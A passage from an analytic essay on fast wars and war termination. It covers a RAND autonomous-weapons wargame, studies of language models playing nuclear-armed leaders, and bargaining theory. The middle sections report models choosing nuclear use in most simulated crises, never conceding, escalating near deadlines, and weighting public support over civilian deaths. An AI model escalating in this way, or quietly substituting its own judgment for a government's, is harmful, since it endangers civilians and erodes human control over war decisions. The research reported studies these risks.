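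The usual historical analogy is the crisis of July 1914, with railway timetables in place of software. On this account, Russia's mobilisation obliged Germany to mobilise and attack before the Russians were ready, and statesmen lost control because they had to keep to their own schedules. Van Evera (1984) describes a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, which gave each army a reason to hurry. The historian Marc Trachtenberg objects that leaders understood what mobilisation meant. When the tsar ordered it on 30 July, he and his ministers knew that war would probably follow. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had already backed Austria against Serbia, which Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, calls a "calculated risk". A contribution to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on Trachtenberg's work adds that the approach of war itself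 pushed governments to seek a compromise. If Trachtenberg is right, 1914 is a poor precedent for leaders who learn of a battle after it has happened, but a better one for the earlier decision to switch the software on, since leaders can understand that risk too.

### The RAND wargame

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a game and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a China that dominated East Asia, and every side had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

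People played the governments and chose how much freedom to give their machines. Three arrangements are common. A person in the loop makes the final decision on each action. A person on the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself, and the person can step in. With people out of the loop, the machine decides alone. In the game, Japan and the United States mostly kept decisions with people and sent machines into danger. China left more decisions to AI but had more people aboard its ships and submarines.

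According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article, the Americans launched a cyberattack after China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The attack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system but had little effect, because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, but China only watched.

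China's AI next recommended a blockade of Japan, which consisted of one destroyer outside one port. The American players could not see the point of it, and it failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine. Wong recalls these first deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired a large salvo of missiles at the allied fleet, which took casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

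RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to escalation that neither side intended. The players also switched more systems to automatic to signal resolve. RAND suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals to de-escalate.

The moves in the game support the finding about signals better than the one about speed. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what it was for, and a slower one would have confused them just as much. China may have thought that sinking an unmanned ship carried little risk, but the loss still brought in allied forces to hunt Chinese submarines. It was people who decided to sink the crewed submarine. The game also complicates the case for keeping people in control, because the allies' more cautious arrangement let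 China decide when to escalate. But this was one game, and different players might have made different choices.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

The machines in RAND's scenario were imaginary, but researchers can now have a real AI system, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, play a national leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three of the most capable models available at the time.

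Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The simulation used seven kinds of crisis, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

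At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table's figures for wins exclude games between two copies of the same model, but its nuclear columns include them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 64% of games |
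| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games | 36% of games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games | 29% of games |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline, which is the most relevant result for political tempo. It used them in every game that would end on a known turn, but in only 17 per cent of games without a deadline, where it was so restrained that its opponents began ignoring it. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, one turn before the deadline, it chose a broad nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Half of the 12 games with deadlines ended on the last turn or within two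 turns of it.

In 329 turns, the models never chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting position, in about 7 per cent of moves. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne also looked for signs that the models recognised Clausewitz's culminating point. Claude occasionally stopped to consolidate its gains, but the models usually pressed on.

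A leader that never concedes could not have made the peace of Nikolsburg or accepted the armistice line in Korea. The game's rules probably contributed to this refusal to concede. Every game had a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance, so a compromise that left both states safe could still count as a defeat for one of them.

Payne points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the effect of time cannot be fully separated from the effect of each scenario's story. The sample of 21 games is small, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may have encouraged some of the wilder play. The companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

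In an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave the same US-China crisis scenario to more than a hundred national security experts and several models. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

### Why the models escalate

One explanation is the models' training data. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) note that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written on ending a nuclear war or living with defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration. Panda and Reddie add that games between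 models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games leads AI players to escalate. They placed two nuclear-armed AI players, Red and Blue, in a border crisis and let them write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

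The result most relevant to war aims is that an instruction to win led to war, while extra weapons did not. League and Dawson acknowledge that this evidence is thin because they ran each version only a few times. They cannot tell whether their peaceful games differed from Payne's because of the open-ended aims or because the players wrote their own moves, and they propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. They also describe a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events. The model was probably reproducing the historical record, which is a bad sign for its ability to give useful advice in a new kind of crisis.

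*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) builds on the idea that if instructions can cause escalation, they may also be able to reduce it. It adapted an earlier experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested tended to escalate. Copies of one small model played eight fictional nations that dealt with each other for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, which the experimenters scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score per nation was 6.37 with ordinary settings.

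Elbaum and Panter lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and in separate runs added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
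| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation produced only an 8 per cent reduction. When told to think about de-escalation, the nations took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They tested one model from one peaceful starting point, and the nations still escalated somewhat in every version. They chose a model with little safety training, which made the test harder, but no opponent tried to exploit the nations' new restraint. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model because of its restraint. Elbaum and Panter also had no way to measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. Their experiment shows that a few words can make a model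 less aggressive, but not whether it would then serve its government well.

### When a model would choose war

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, studied an earlier decision, which is whether to start a war at all. The experiment used five stories that resemble recent or feared wars, including an invasion to disarm a dictator and an attack on a self-governing island. Each story came with seven facts that could be high or low, or in one case closing or stable:

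- the chance of a quick victory
- support at home
- the attacker's military deaths
- civilian deaths in the invaded country
- damage to the economy
- foreign condemnation
- whether the opportunity to act was about to close

Seven facts with two possible values each give 128 combinations. Across five stories, that makes 640 versions. Chupilkin gave each version to GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, 100 times and asked it to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The 64,000 answers averaged about 35.

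Strong support at home raised the score by about 26 points and a good chance of quick victory by about 23. Foreign condemnation lowered it by 9, military deaths by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian deaths by 6. Chupilkin describes these four factors as having around half the effect of the two main ones, but each had two-fifths of the effect or less. The two main factors also reinforced each other. A good chance of quick victory added 31 points when the public supported the war and only 15 when it did not.

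A model that reacts this strongly to the promise of a quick win could give bad advice to a government already inclined to the short-war fallacy. American planners in 2003 could have truthfully reported a high chance of taking Baghdad quickly. None of the seven facts covered what would happen after the capital fell, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have given that any weight.

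The closing window was the only fact about time in the stories, and it barely affected GPT-4o mini. When Chupilkin tried one of the stories on four other models, the closing window raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 19 points. Strangely, Sonnet was less willing to invade when victory was likely. Average scores on that story ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Sonnet. These differences are hard to reconcile with Chupilkin's description of the results as remarkably consistent across models. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and answering a single question is very different from managing a crisis.

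### Turns and clock time

None of these experiments with language models measured the effect of real-time speed. In a turn-based game each side gets one move per turn, whether the turn represents a second or a month, and the next turn begins only after both have moved. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time to think. The results under those deadlines are evidence about how a model behaves when it is about to lose, which could also happen in a slow war.

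This also makes the remedies look faster than they might be. Elbaum and Panter's most effective instruction asked the model to write up to 250 words of private thoughts before acting. The other nations waited while it wrote, but an enemy missile would keep approaching during that time.

A proper test would keep the scenario and the models the same and change only the pace. The software could exchange one move, ten moves or a hundred before the human leaders received a report and could stop the exchange. If the hundred-move version ended in war much more often, that would be good evidence for the central claim about flash wars. Without such a test, the claim rests on reasoning and on cases from other fields, such as the 2010 flash crash.

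### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, doubt that AI will produce fast robotic wars. They draw on economics to divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises as data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgment about which outcome is worth having, and an action. Modern AI makes predictions faster and more cheaply. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of the argument in The National Interest, gives the example that software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

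As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, just as cheaper cars increase the demand for roads. Companies such as Amazon can often get both, because they record millions of similar sales and know that they want to make money. In war, the enemy hides and falsifies data, and people on the same side disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated organisations, and their enemies to attack their data and judgment. This would create more uncertainty, friction and controversy, and give people a greater role.

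When software speeds up prediction, other steps soon become the main source of delay in wartime decisions. A staff might take ten hours to decide on an attack, spending two on collecting data, five on predicting the results, two on judging whether they are worth it and one on issuing orders. Software that made prediction instant would cut the total to five hours, and any further reduction would have to come from the other steps. A cabinet deciding what to demand from a defeated enemy probably spends most of its time on judgment, so it would gain much less from faster prediction.

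The war with Iran roughly fits this argument. Software sped up the strikes but not the decisions on American terms, and old data led to the strike on the school at Minab.

The argument does not rule out a flash war. Automation is easiest where people can make the judgment beforehand, and "shoot down anything about to hit this ship" is a very clear rule. The danger is that software will apply such a rule quickly even when its data are wrong. A war could therefore include seconds of very fast fighting within months of slow argument. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), calls human judgment an "organizational strength" but also a "strategic liability".

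### Would delegation spread upwards?

Others expect governments to hand machines strategic decisions as well as ship defence. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* examines the risks of letting machines control escalation. A government that fears an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces before it can reply has a reason to automate the reply, and smaller nuclear powers are more likely to be in that position. Elbaum and Panter treat it as inevitable that militaries will adopt AI for political and strategic questions after tactical ones.

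States still seem unlikely to delegate nuclear decisions fully to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an AI making these decisions would have to resist enemies who fed it false data, which has proved very difficult, and that there are no nuclear wars to train it on. American law and an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents also call for human control of nuclear weapons.

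It is more plausible that leaders will delegate some of their judgment to AI without realizing it. According to an article published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, the line between machine prediction and human judgment will become increasingly blurred. Chupilkin's experiment shows how this could happen. GPT-4o mini gave public support about four times as much weight as civilian deaths in its answers, although nobody had told it to. A minister who asked such a model whether to intervene would get a judgment about what matters along with the prediction, and might not notice. The minister would still make the final decision, so the rules on human approval would be satisfied.

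Goldfarb and Lindsay have the stronger argument, that human judgment determines the outcome. The aim that people gave Red determined it in League and Dawson's games, and an instruction of fewer than 50 words did so in Elbaum and Panter's. But the people who make these judgments may not be ministers, and they may not know they are making them. A contractor or a staff officer could write the instruction months before a crisis. If the fighting then ran at machine speed, the government would have no time to reconsider the wording.

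## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the simulated crises, AI players went to war when told to win, but not when given extra weapons. The real wars also differed widely in their aims and in how long it took to make peace.

| War | Decisive fighting | From victory to settlement | Winner's aim | Could someone still negotiate? | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia against Austria, 1866 | 8 days | 23 days | Push Austria out of German affairs | Yes, the emperor | Yes |
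| Prussia against France, 1870–71 | About 6 weeks | Almost 5 months to an armistice | Unite Germany, later also take Alsace | Only a new, unelected government | Unity did, but France kept a grievance |
| United States in Korea, 1950 | About 2 weeks | Nearly 3 years to an armistice | Save South Korea, then unite Korea | Yes, but nobody had sent terms | South Korea survived, unification failed |
| India against Pakistan, 1971 | 13 days | Surrender at once, talks after 7 months | An Awami League government in the east | Yes | Yes in Bangladesh, not over Kashmir |
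| Argentina in the Falklands, 1982 | Hours | None | Hold the islands and negotiate | Yes, but Britain refused | No, Britain retook them |
| Coalition against Iraq, 1991 | 100 hours on the ground | Just over a month | Free Kuwait, secure the Gulf | Yes | Kuwait did, the Gulf needed 12 years of containment |
| United States and Britain in Iraq, 2003 | 3 weeks | None | Remove Saddam and his weapons programmes | No | Saddam's rule ended, an insurgency followed |
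| Azerbaijan in Karabakh, 2023 | 1 day | Ceasefire at once, treaty unsigned in early 2026 | Control the region | Yes | So far |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | 12 days | Ceasefire at once, no settlement | Stop the nuclear programme | Yes | No, war resumed after 8 months |
| United States and Israel against Iran, 2026 | Under 6 weeks to the first ceasefire | None by early December | Regime change, no nuclear weapon | Yes, after the supreme leader's death | The June memorandum lasted 3 weeks |

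Speed does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Argentina took the Falklands in hours and lost them within eleven weeks, while Azerbaijan took Karabakh in a day and has kept it. Having someone to negotiate with does not distinguish them either, because the losing side had someone in that role in most of the failures too.

The cases divide better by whether anyone who rejected the result could still overturn it. China could in Korea, as could Britain in the Falklands, armed Iraqis after 2003, and Iran's government at the Strait of Hormuz. In East Pakistan and Karabakh, nobody could. Austria in 1866 is an exception because it kept its army, but Bismarck's terms gave it little reason to fight on. This pattern is easy to find in hindsight, and with only ten wars, several other patterns could fit too.

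Cases chosen because they are striking cannot show how often fast victories fail. Suppose 20 out of 100 quick victories brought no lasting result. A writer who chose six of those failures and four of the successes would have a sample with a 60 per cent failure rate, and readers could not infer the true rate of 20 per cent from it. Altman's data on land seizures include many obscure cases, but they count attempts rather than lasting gains.

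The table also contains no slow campaigns for comparison. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) cites an average length of about fifteen months for 78 wars fought between 1816 and 1985, thirteen of which lasted three years or more.

### The range of possible settlements

Scholars used to explain war mainly as a contest for victory. Since the mid-1990s, many have come to see it as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than a deal they might have made without fighting, as *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes. This approach helps explain why a victory that improves one side's position may still not produce a settlement.

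*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets out the standard model. Two states, A and B, dispute something they could divide, such as territory, and *x* is A's share, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*. Fighting costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured on the same scale as the prize. A therefore expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer a peaceful division to war whenever *x* lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because war is costly for both, this bargaining range always exists in the basic model.

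Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Each side can pay $20 to fight for a 50 per cent chance of the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war.

The model assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to divide. The immediate dispute before the war of 1870 was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that alternating kings would have been unworkable at home. But he thinks governments can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, so he looks elsewhere for the main causes of war.

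A victory changes the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A wins a fast battle in the $100 dispute, raising its chance of winning the war from 50 to 90 per cent, and further fighting would still cost each side $20. The least A would accept rises from $30 to $70, which was the most B would have given up before the battle. Every division that both sides would have preferred to war that morning is now too little for A, so the terms that the cabinet drafted the week before are out of date.

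It can be reasonable for a government to ask for more after a victory, as long as it doesn't overestimate *p*. After Inchon, the chance of defeating North Korea's army was very high, but the chance of uniting Korea also depended on China. When China intervened, American demands shrank again, as the model predicts.

### Secrets and surprise

The range can disappear if both sides are too confident. If A puts its chance of winning at *p* and B puts its chance at *r*, they will demand at least *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *r* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. The two demands fit within the prize only if *p* + *r* − 1 is no greater than *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the $100 dispute, if both sides feel 75 per cent sure of winning, each would demand at least $55. In Fearon's extreme version, both feel certain of victory and each demand $80.

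Two rational governments with the same information should reach similar estimates, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to private information, which one side has and the other lacks. The governments could in principle tell each other what they know. But each wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans, and the other side knows this.

His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, and Russia might have agreed if it had known how strong Japan was. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining convincingly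 how it meant to win could have spoiled the plan.

The more a fast opening attack depends on surprise, the less of the plan a government can reveal to get a settlement without fighting.

### What battles and offers reveal

Fighting can correct false estimates. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war in which the sides learn from battles and from each other's offers. Offers are easier to manipulate than battle results, which are hard to fake but affected by luck. Refusing an offer can still reveal a great deal, because the side that refuses accepts the losses of more fighting.

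In a simplified version, the enemy is either weak or strong, and A at first thinks the two equally likely. A wins 70 per cent of its battles against a weak enemy and 40 per cent against a strong one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the enemy is weak is 64 per cent after one victory, 84 per cent after three in a row and 94 per cent after five. If A makes an offer that only a weak enemy would accept and the enemy refuses, A learns at once that the enemy is strong.

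Slantchev's full model has three kinds of enemy, and both sides can make offers. If both sides are patient enough, the weakest enemy accepts the first offer. After one battle, an enemy of medium strength makes an acceptable counteroffer, while the strongest makes one that it knows A will refuse. A and the strongest enemy settle after a second battle. To settle, the sides need to agree only on how likely each outcome is, not on who would win. Slantchev calls this convergence, and argues that fighting stops being useful once the sides can learn nothing more from it.

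Offers reveal so much in this model partly because the players must keep making them. Real governments can refuse to talk, and Slantchev suggests they often do because talking would reveal too much. The terms also depend on the military position when the sides agree, so both have a reason to seek a last-minute advantage, as Prussia did outside Pressburg in 1866.

According to *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, bargaining during the fighting does not fully reveal how much one side wants to conquer, contrary to the usual results. In October 1950, the American advance was good evidence of what MacArthur's army could do, but much poorer evidence of whether it would stop at the Chinese border.

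Better information can also lead to war. In Powell's example, Britain in 1939 grew more certain about Hitler's aims and concluded that it could not satisfy him. The standard models leave out such cases because they assume that two fully informed governments would always settle.

### When battles and offers come at different speeds

Slantchev's model has exactly one battle after each rejected offer, so it cannot directly show what happens when fighting speeds up and diplomacy doesn't. A small extension illustrates the effect. Suppose each side needs three more victories than defeats to win the war outright, and A wins 70 per cent of battles. If three battles take place before the next offer, A wins all three 34 per cent of the time and loses all three 3 per cent of the time, so more than a third of such wars would end in complete victory before anyone made another offer. With one battle per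 offer, the sides would have had two more chances to settle first.

A will probably win in this example and may be happy with that result. But complete victory leaves the winner with no one to negotiate a settlement with, as the Americans found in Baghdad in 2003.

Theorists have more often studied the opposite case, in which offers come faster than battles. In *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), Robert Powell allowed any number of offers between battles fought at fixed intervals. Fearon and Jin summarise his results in *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021) and extend them to continuous fighting. The effect of faster offers depends on what the sides are uncertain about.

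If the only uncertainty is about how much the enemy will endure, rapid offers prevent the war or end it quickly. The enemy knows that a better offer will follow in a moment, because the side making offers cannot credibly promise to stop improving them. So the offer rises almost immediately to a level that even the most determined enemy would accept. In Powell's version, the sides settle before the first battle if they have time for enough offers.

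Uncertainty about military strength is harder to overcome. Powell found that the sides may have to fight at least one battle, no matter how many offers they can make first. In Fearon and Jin's version, the war can last for years even when offers take almost no time. They compare the problem to buying a used car, where a seller who eagerly accepts a price may be selling a bad car. An enemy that accepts generous terms may likewise reveal that it was weak, and the side that made the offer can then go back to war for more. A weak enemy therefore has reason to be careful about accepting. The sides can go for long stretches without making serious offers or changing their stated war aims much. Eventually the fighting reveals enough for one side to make an offer that the other is sure to accept.

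This suggests that quicker diplomacy helps most when the armies' relative strength is already clear and the dispute is about how much each side will endure. It helps less when neither side trusts the other to keep a bargain after learning how weak its opponent is. Fearon and Jin accept that the time needed to prepare offers may matter in some wars, but do not think it is usually the main factor in how long wars last. The cases mostly support this view, since the French and German terms in 1870, and the American and Iranian terms in 2026, were too far apart for faster talks to help much.

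Faster fighting can help an attacker learn early that the enemy is stronger than expected. When a strong enemy is more likely than a weak one to survive a period of fighting, survival is evidence of strength. A very heavy opening attack is a severe test, so it can provide that evidence early. The government still has to act on what it learns. Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender even after its regime had survived the death of its supreme leader.

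### Promises that neither side can trust

Two governments may know everything about each other and still fight, because neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Each would do even better by shooting the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to.

Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B attacks first. A will keep a peaceful bargain only if its share is at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will leave A no more than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so no bargain can hold if *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the $100 dispute, suppose A has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30 per cent chance if B does. A then needs at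 least $55 to stay at peace, but B would rather attack than leave A more than $50.

Faster targeting could widen the gap between *p*<sub>f</sub> and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it lets the first attacker destroy the other side's forces before they can reply. But the same software can also help a defender find and stop the attack. New weapons may also make both total victory and total defeat more likely, which could make war less attractive to governments that care most about survival. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages have made war more likely in a few cases, but he doubts they have often been large enough to rule out every bargain.

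Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of commitment problem, including this one. An invented example shows why the speed of the shift matters. A and B dispute a revenue of $1 billion a year for ten years, and a war would cost each $1 billion. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 30 per cent chance next year.

- If A fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of $10 billion minus its costs, or $6 billion.
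- If A waits, B can give it the whole first year's revenue, $1 billion. After that, B needs to offer only what A could then get by fighting, which is 30 per cent of $9 billion minus costs, or $1.7 billion. A's total is $2.7 billion.

A therefore attacks. Both would do better with a permanent split of $7 billion for A and $3 billion for B, but B cannot guarantee that it will honour the deal once it is stronger. If A's chance of winning fell only to 68 per cent, waiting would be worth up to $6.12 billion to A, and B could buy peace.

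In this theory, "rapid" describes how quickly power shifts, not tactical speed, but a fast victory can cause a rapid shift. The loser then has to consider whether the winner will demand more later, and a ceasefire that requires it to disarm may look more dangerous than fighting on. Winners can reduce this fear by demanding less or by leaving the loser able to defend itself. Prussia did both with Austria in 1866, whereas Iran's leaders had little reason to trust a promise after two attacks during negotiations.

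Powell also describes a reason for war that has little to do with bargaining over the next offer. A government may decide that one war would cost less than deterring an enemy indefinitely. That reasoning could explain the American decision to overthrow Saddam after twelve years of containment, provided the government counted the cost of what came after him.

### Strikes made during a decision

The number of strikes an air campaign makes while a government decides equals the strike rate multiplied by the decision time. The table applies this to the 13,000 targets of the 2026 campaign and a three-day review of war aims, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

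| Strike rate | Strikes during a three-day review | Time to strike 13,000 targets | Time to make 1,500 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 a day | 1,500 | 26 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 an hour | 72,000 | 13 hours | 90 minutes |

The forces complete about 12 per cent of the list during the review at 500 strikes a day, but finish it on the first day at 1,000 an hour. At the faster rate, the government would have to decide within 90 minutes to limit the strikes during its review to 1,500.

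The lower rate is Arquilla's estimate for the opening weeks in Iran. The whole campaign, up to the April ceasefire, averaged about 330 a day. The first day was faster, at more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes that as ten times what was possible before Maven. At that rate, a three-day review would cover at least 3,000 strikes.

The higher rate goes back to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that army leaders hoped the corps's firing units could make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one.

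Later accounts blurred that distinction. That same month, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* correctly quoted the goal as 1,000 tactical decisions, although its headline referred to targets. During the war with Iran, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* described a system that could already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes. Arquilla wrote of an ambition to strike that many.

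The 72,000 strikes are therefore an upper limit. If officers dismissed half the targets, the figure would be 36,000 and the list would last 26 hours. An air force would probably run short of weapons or worthwhile targets well before that. But staffing may be less of a limit than it used to be. Probasco found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

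The main consequence for bargaining is that an attacker can use up its leverage before it has terms to offer. The enemy makes concessions to avoid future strikes, so an attacker that finishes its target list in 13 hours has less left to threaten by the time its ministers agree on what they want.

The number of strikes is a poor measure of political change, since the one that killed Khamenei mattered more than thousands of others. The arithmetic also leaves out that a government can order a pause, which brings the strike rate to zero, or shorten the time it needs to decide by settling its aims before the war, as India's did in 1971.

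### Aims that need the loser's cooperation

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan has compared wars by what the stronger side wanted. She separates aims that a state can achieve with brute force, such as taking territory or removing a government, from those that need the other side to comply. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises her 2008 study of military interventions by major powers:

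| Type of aim | Average length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable by brute force | 15 months | 75% |
| Dependent on the target's compliance | 36 months | Under 50% |

Both differences are large, and they could make a simple comparison of short and long wars misleading. If brute-force aims take less time and succeed more often, short wars will look more successful even if speed contributes nothing. Sullivan measured how long interventions lasted rather than how fast the forces fought, so her findings bear on tactical speed only indirectly.

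Iraq shows how one war can contain both kinds of aim. In the University of Georgia's *Power play*, Sullivan gives driving Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing Saddam in 2003 as examples of brute-force aims. Stopping the sectarian violence and building support for the new government required Iraqis to cooperate. On this reading, the three-week campaign of 2003 accomplished the task that force could, and the Americans then faced a different one.

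The categories fit most of the other wars reasonably well. Azerbaijan could take Karabakh by force, while the United States needed Iran's cooperation to make shipping through Hormuz safe. The categories work less well for the Falklands, where Argentina achieved a brute-force aim in a morning but still needed Britain to accept the result. Prussia needed Austria's consent in 1866, and Bismarck got it within weeks by demanding little, which suggests that how much a winner demands may matter as much as whether it needs the loser's compliance at all.

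### Armies that dissolve

Alexander Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) covers foreign-imposed regime changes over about two centuries. Downes finds that they make civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and that they do not make conflict between the intervening state and its target less likely.

Downes gives two main reasons. Overthrowing a government can cause its army to disintegrate, which leaves thousands of armed men free to start an insurgency. The new leader also has to satisfy both the foreign power and the local population. Because they often want different things, the leader risks a revolt by pleasing the foreign power and conflict with that power by pleasing the population.

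Iraq in 2003 fits the first reason closely. A fast collapse may add to the danger, because soldiers go home with their weapons before the invader can offer them pay or take them prisoner. But a fast victory does not always dissolve the losing army, as Pakistan's orderly surrender in the east showed. In Iraq, Bremer's later order caused part of the damage. Downes's finding is mainly about removing governments, and only indirectly about how quickly they are removed.

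A civil war set off by an invasion will probably last for years. According to figures Powell cites, 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Reaching Baghdad three weeks sooner would matter very little in a war of that length.

### Ceasefires imposed from outside

A fast war can also end before the sides have learned enough to agree on terms. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that peace is fragile when one side still thinks another war would get it a better deal. They found that ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail, and that ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently favored one side. Such wars give both sides a clearer idea of what they would gain or lose by fighting again, which is also the central point of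 Slantchev's model.

"Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. The difference is also hard to interpret, because outsiders may intervene most in the wars that are hardest to settle. The ceasefires they press for would then fail more often even if the pressure did no harm.

*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) tried to deal with this by matching similar ceasefires with and without outside pressure, in a sample from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-run effect. A general warning against outside interference is therefore too simple. An outsider willing to use force can change what the former enemies expect to gain from another war, which a diplomatic appeal may not do.

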